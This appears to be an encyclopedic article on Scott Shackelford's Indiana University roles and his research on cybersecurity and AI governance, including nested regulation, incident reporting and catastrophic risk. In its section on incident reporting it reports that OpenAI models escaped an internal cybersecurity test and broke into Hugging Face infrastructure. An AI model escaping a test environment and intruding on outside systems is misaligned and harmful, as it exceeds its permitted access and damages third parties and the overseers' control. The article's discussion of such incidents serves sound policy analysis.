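The Workshop in Political Theory and Policy Analysis, as the Ostroms called it in 1973, is much older than the clinic it later housed. In July 2012 the geographer Tom Evans and Burney Fischer, who had done research with Elinor Ostrom, became co-directors, replacing the director, Michael McGinnis, according to Indiana Daily Student's *Ostrom workshop directors announced* (2012). The economist Lee Alston later led the Workshop for five years.

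Shackelford became acting director in August 2019, as WISH-TV's *IU’s Ostrom Workshop names executive director* reported. The university named him executive director on 3 February 2020, and Alston returned to teaching and research. The Workshop then had more than 650 affiliates around the world, according to Indiana Daily Student's *IU's Ostrom Workshop appoints new executive director*. Shackelford was already running its programme on cybersecurity and Internet governance when the university announced the master's degree. He kept that job, and a directory Indiana University published in October 2024 lists both titles.

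Although Shackelford is a cybersecurity lawyer, the new programme that can be dated most clearly to his term, Commons Governance, returned to Elinor Ostrom's own field. It began during the COVID-19 pandemic under William Blomquist, a water resources specialist and one of her former doctoral students. When Blomquist retired in summer 2021, Insa Theesfeld, an agricultural policy professor in Germany, took over as interim director. She was also president of the International Association for the Study of the Commons, the field's main professional body, which Ostrom had helped to found. Indiana University quotes Shackelford as saying that the programme built on the Workshop's "historic strengths".

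The Workshop now has seven research programmes. By October 2024 Angie Raymond was directing the one on data management and information governance. Another covers space governance, and its projects combine two of Shackelford's long-standing interests. According to the Ostrom Workshop, one project aims at "an integrated theory of space-cyber power" and another deals with the cybersecurity of European space systems. The start dates of the data and space programmes are less certain, so he may have inherited one or both. The remaining programmes cover the environment, food and farming, and political economy.

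The 2024 directory also lists a specialist in developing grant proposals. The Workshop offers other researchers seed money and help with applications. It also became the administrative home of the cybersecurity clinic, whose work Google's grant supported.

Independent assessments of his leadership are scarce. The student newspaper and WISH-TV covered his appointment, but both relied on praise from Jeff Zaleski, the university's interim vice provost for research.

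### The Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research

In 2022 Shackelford also became executive director of the Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR), where he had been a senior fellow. Indiana University founded the center in 2003, and its earlier executive directors included Fred Cate, a law professor, and Von Welch. CACR does more practical work than the Workshop. Before Shackelford took over, it had helped protect research projects funded by the National Science Foundation and prepared election officials in all 92 Indiana counties for possible cyber incidents in 2020, according to the university.

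In the year he took over, Indiana and Purdue universities began assessing the cybersecurity of local governments for the Indiana Office of Technology, under a four-year, $4 million award. The programme, called Cybertrack, gives each government a short list of priorities, and later expanded to water and wastewater systems. The universities had finished nearly 100 assessments at the time of 95.3 WIKI's report, *IOT & IDEM Expand Cybersecurity Assessment Program with Purdue and IU*, and were due to complete at least 342 by the end of 2026. If the whole award went on 342 assessments, each would cost just under $12,000, which suggests how much the clinic's clients save by getting free advice.

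Shackelford expected the assessments to produce work for the clinic. CACR and Purdue would find the weaknesses, and students could then help a town fix some of them. For about three years he was well placed to connect the two, because he led both CACR and the Workshop, the clinic's administrative home.

### Vice chancellor for research

Shackelford took up his current post in August 2025 after an internal search. He reports to Russell Mumper, who oversees research across all of Indiana University's campuses, and David Reingold, the Bloomington chancellor. Reingold had started two months earlier as the campus's first chancellor since 2006. In Indiana University Bloomington's *Chancellor's Message* (2025), he announced the appointment and set a goal of moving the campus's research standing towards the top third of the Big Ten, a group of large American universities.

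According to the Indiana Daily Student's *Who's who in IU's administration?*, the job includes encouraging large research projects, guiding changes to the rules on tenure and promotion, and helping to decide who gets research space. He also sits in the chancellor's cabinet. The work on tenure could matter most in the long run, because younger academics learn from those rules what kind of research the university will reward.

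Shackelford appears to have a small staff. The organisation chart of IU Research, the university-wide research administration, shows one project management specialist under him, while other officials manage grants, compliance, research security and the sale of inventions. The chart may omit staff who report to him through the chancellor's office.

There is little public evidence yet of what he has achieved in the post. In April 2026 he was one of 23 people named to a committee to find a new provost, the campus's chief academic officer and second in command, according to Indiana University's *Committee named in search for IU Bloomington provost* (2026). Indiana Daily Student's *John Ciorciari appointed to IU Bloomington provost position* (2026) reports that the job went to John Ciorciari, who had been interim provost since February.

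It is unclear who has led the Workshop and CACR since he moved. CACR's profile of Shackelford lists him as its executive director from 2022 to 2025 and as a senior fellow now. The directory from October 2024 is the last firm evidence that he was executive director of the Workshop. He has probably left that post too, since the April 2026 announcement of the provost search listed only his professorship and his research office. In the summer of 2026, neither the Ostrom Workshop's *Meet our directors and advisors* page nor CACR's home page named an executive director, though an older university profile still listed Shackelford in both jobs.

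## From cybersecurity to AI governance

Shackelford wrote about automated decisions for several years before he took on AI governance as a whole. In 2014 he and Angie Raymond, who later directed the Ostrom Workshop's programme on data, published an article asking whether an algorithm should decide legal cases. In 2018 they published "Building a Better HAL 9000", an article about bias in algorithms, with Emma Arrington Stone Young.

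His first article on AI in general followed a year later. *Governing AI* (Shackelford and Dockery, 2019) covered the United States, the European Union and China, with special attention to autonomous vehicles. Rachel Dockery was a researcher at Indiana's law school. They dated their draft October 2019, and the *Cornell Journal of Law and Public Policy* published the article in 2021.

Shackelford's work on AI governance was closely related to his earlier work on connected devices, since hackers can take over a driverless car, which also makes its own decisions. In an article, Shackelford and Dockery observed that regulators at every level were considering new rules with little idea of how those rules would fit together. They proposed "nested" governance, in which smaller rule-making bodies work inside larger ones. For a driverless car, a national agency might set crash standards, a state might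 license the operator, and a city might decide where passengers can get in and out. H2O's open casebook *AI and the Law* assigns three sections of the article to law students as an overview of corporate and international governance.

AI has remained a small part of Shackelford's work. His curriculum vitae, which ends in 2022, lists ten articles dated 2021 or later, including forthcoming ones. Judging by their titles, two are about AI. Most of the others concern cybersecurity, along with subjects such as transatlantic data transfers and blockchain-based local electricity grids.

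### Comparing national AI strategies

In *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?* (2022), Shackelford, Asare and colleagues asked whether governments were settling on the same principles for AI. The answer could matter in law because states that behave consistently out of a sense of legal duty can create binding custom without a treaty. That route would probably have appealed to Shackelford, who thought a worldwide agreement on cyberattacks unlikely.

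The method resembled that of his earlier comparison of national cybersecurity strategies. The team chose seven themes: transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fairness, human-centred design and public benefit. They listed keywords for each theme, counted how often the words appeared in the strategies, and read the documents for context. They describe the study as covering more than forty strategies, although, according to a footnote, they counted keywords in only 27.

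Public benefit came first and accountability second, with the other five themes far behind. Governments wrote most about healthcare, education and transport. India wanted robots to weed fields and harvest crops, and New Zealand cited an estimate that algorithms could save the world's health sector up to $100 billion a year. The team concluded that these similar priorities gave countries a strong reason to cooperate on shared norms.

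The word counts are too crude to support much of that conclusion. The keywords for public benefit include "economy", "services" and "improvement", so a plan for faster growth would score well even if it promised the public nothing else. The strategies ranged from 3,214 to 65,708 words, and the team pooled the counts before working out each theme's share, so the longest strategy could affect the result about twenty times as much as the shortest.

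Reading the documents revealed disagreements that the counts did not show. China, Singapore and South Korea wanted to use AI to increase security, while France and Canada warned that security systems could lead to mass surveillance. Both groups would score highly on "security". Even where governments agree, publishing a strategy falls far short of acting out of legal duty.

The team was harder on the United States. They found that its strategy lacked a clear timeline, measurable milestones and enough money, and that the Defense Department's AI plans did not discuss human rights. They also disliked talk of an "AI race", citing a warning from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that such language encourages people to cut corners on ethics and safety.

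Above all, they suggested that governments consider combining their AI and cybersecurity strategies into one strategy for data and the Internet, because separate strategies leave policymakers reacting to the latest technology. They proposed sustainable development as a common aim, and called for research on city and state strategies and on efforts to control deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI.

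Shackelford and his co-authors admit that nobody knows whether national cybersecurity strategies have worked, and that a word like "fairness" can become meaningless if nobody defines it. Countries seem to agree fairly easily on such general language. Forty had signed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, had endorsed them. The co-authors also point out that technology companies earn money from clicks and growth, a business model that has little room for personal autonomy. A government strategy does not change that unless regulation or money follows.

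### Is AI a commons?

Ostrom's theory came from fisheries and other resources that users can exhaust, and it fits AI models poorly. One person's question to a chatbot takes nothing from the next person except some computing time, and the company can shut out anyone who doesn't pay. Inna Kouper of Indiana University and four colleagues wrote in a conference abstract, published in IASC's *Power, Participation, and Heterogeneity in Knowledge Commons* (2025), that AI can be a club, private or public good, depending on the context, though it shares some of the vulnerability of common-pool resources. A paid chatbot is a club good, for example, while a model that anyone can download is close to a public good.

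The Ostrom Workshop has a more practical project on AI and shared knowledge with Indiana's computing school and libraries. The partners are planning a prototype that would use AI to help people search and look after social science databases, according to the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a federal agency. They also intend to write a governance framework for it.

The commons comparison works better for what surrounds a model than for the model itself. Each convincing fake video makes genuine footage easier to dismiss, and the person who made the fake suffers almost none of that harm. Safety testing can also create a collective action problem. Suppose three companies are about to release new models. If only one waits a month to run more tests, it avoids $50 million in expected lawsuits and repairs but loses $200 million in sales to the other two, so it releases on time. If all three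 wait, customers have nowhere else to go. Each company then loses perhaps $30 million in sales and still avoids the $50 million, which leaves it about $20 million better off.

Three companies can reach a deal more easily than a thousand could, which favours Ostrom's approach. But the fishers she studied could see one another's boats, whereas AI companies train their models in private. The fishers also suffered from their own overfishing, while much of the harm from a badly tested model would fall on people outside the deal. And competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products.

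For these reasons, the handful of companies building the most powerful models probably need a central regulator that can inspect them. Having so few companies to oversee makes the regulator's job easier. The case for a central regulator is weaker for the many organisations that use AI in hiring, medicine or transport, where existing regulators know the work, and for models that anyone can download and alter.

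### Standards, duties of care and investigations

In 2015, Shackelford and his co-authors asked whether NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework might come to define reasonable care in court. The same could happen with AI, for which NIST published a voluntary framework in 2023. American tort law already requires developers of advanced AI to take reasonable care, and industry standards can strongly influence how judges apply that duty, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

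The comparison is weaker when it comes to what a standard can require. A cybersecurity standard can require a company to install updates, which reliably close known holes. Developers know much less about how to make a large model behave reliably, so a court would find it harder to decide what a careful developer should have done.

Some legislators have written new duties instead. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring organisations that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to avoid algorithmic discrimination. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* objects that such laws favour well-resourced organisations. It also says that complying with Colorado's law earned a company only a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, which an opponent could still disprove. The worry about small organisations is reasonable, but the second objection is less convincing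 because absolute protection would cover a company that did all the paperwork and discriminated anyway.

Incident investigation may transfer best from cybersecurity to AI. In March 2021, Shackelford and Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the board that investigates plane crashes, proposed an equivalent board for cybersecurity in the *Wall Street Journal*. CSET, a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, has since argued for a board that would find the root causes of serious AI incidents. It also warns that separate reporting schemes for each state or industry would produce data that nobody can combine. This is a drawback of having many rule-makers, though they could reduce it by agreeing on a common reporting form.

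Such a board would need companies to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries, and considers near misses as well as actual harm. A near miss in an AI laboratory can be serious. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the European Union's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a research institute on AI and law. LawAI adds that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

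Investigators of an AI incident could run the same model again under similar conditions, an advantage that plane crash investigators lack. They would still need the developer's records, and the Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to demand such evidence. A framework for Utah is also voluntary, so companies that want nothing from the state have no reason to take part. Under it, companies in the state's "sandbox", a scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules, would promise to publish what their investigations find, StateScoop reported.

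### One authority or many

Polycentric governance does not guarantee good results, as Shackelford acknowledges. He and his colleagues wrote that separate efforts by cities, states, countries and companies could be a strength, but "only if such efforts are coordinated", and they expected gridlock otherwise. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy institute, likewise expects overlapping bodies to govern AI worldwide and considers it essential to manage their fragmentation. One example it gives is the increasingly bitter contest to lead the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that had already divided governments in Dubai in 2012.

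Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has called for something much closer to treaty control. In his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed a deal between the United States and China that would ban some uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons, and require safety tests before release. It would also limit how fast AI could automate its own development, and let the two countries pause development altogether if the risks grew too high. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that Amodei also wants to slow China down by restricting its access to chips and American models, which may make China less willing to sign.

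Shackelford's old objections to a cyber arms treaty apply only partly to an agreement on AI. He doubted that inspectors could count hacking programs, and software that speeds up AI research is just as easy to hide. But training the largest models takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find. A deal between two governments also avoids the need to get 193 to agree.

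In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Adam Thierer (2022) argues that Congress cannot keep up with new technology and has handed most of the work to agencies that are also overwhelmed. He favours decentralised governance through "soft law", such as voluntary codes and standards that courts do not directly enforce. Shackelford has also praised voluntary standards and many centres of decision-making, but he gives regulators an important role, and he and his co-authors suspect that the industry's business model is itself a market failure.

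The United States already has many centres. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). In November 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a defence bill to override state AI laws. One idea in that debate was to spare "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) warned that courts might take years to settle what the phrase meant for AI.

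Shackelford had already looked to the states for ideas in March 2022, when he wrote an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations on what could be learned from their laws about "reasonable" cybersecurity. Overriding all state AI laws would end similar experiments with AI rules. But when every state acts alone, companies face fifty separate laws, as they do on data breaches. Federal rules for the developers of the largest models and state rules for many uses of AI would fit his theory.

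### Early decisions and the case for waiting

Some critics of new regulation would rather wait. ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to law, recommends "strategic forbearance", in which governments would use existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence about AI. A bad rule may be hard to repeal, so waiting has value.

*Forks in the Digital Road*, Shackelford's 2024 book with Scott Bradner, is a history of the decisions that gave the Internet its present form. Its premise is that people could have chosen differently. Bradner spent many years in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards.

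Email is an example of such a choice. Its early designers did not make the system verify who sent a message, since the first users were mostly researchers who trusted one another. Engineers have been adding partial checks ever since, but forged messages are still common. Waiting made the problem harder to fix, because millions of people came to depend on the original design. Releasing a powerful AI model for anyone to download is even harder to undo, since the developer cannot recall the copies. History is a limited guide, though, because important decisions are easy to pick out decades later, while regulators have to guess which of today's will matter.

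Shackelford's shorter essays suggest that he became less patient with companies. In June 2019 he wrote for The Conversation, a website for academics, that self-regulation "doesn't have to be bad for the public". In November 2020, just before the presidential election, he wrote that technology firms had tried to stop disinformation and voter intimidation but had "come up short".

### Hacking, elections and catastrophic risk

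Shackelford's cybersecurity work needs the least adaptation where criminals and governments use AI to hack. Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, announced that the US National Academies recommend responding with stronger security practices, better software, faster responses and more sharing of information about threats. Shackelford was recommending much of this before AI could help with an attack, and Indiana's clinic already teaches some of it to small towns. AI makes the work more urgent because towns have less time to fix a flaw before someone finds it.

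His writing on elections is more about hacking and disinformation in general than about AI. *Defending Democracy* (2021), an article he wrote with Raymond and two others, covers digital repression, disinformation and insecure elections. It appeared before cheap AI tools let almost anyone produce a convincing fake recording of a candidate.

By 2022 he had written very little about catastrophic risk from AI. No title on his publication list up to that year concerns an AI catastrophe or alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The warning about the AI race mentions safety only as one of several reasons for countries to cooperate. Both of his main AI articles came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to his position on the systems of 2026.

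Catastrophic risk is also a hard case for his approach. Crash investigators learn from accidents, courts refine the meaning of reasonable care after someone gets hurt, and local rule-makers copy what worked elsewhere. These methods all require time to make mistakes and recover. If one failure could cause huge, irreversible harm, someone would need the authority to stop a dangerous project beforehand, and a loose network of regulators might not agree in time.
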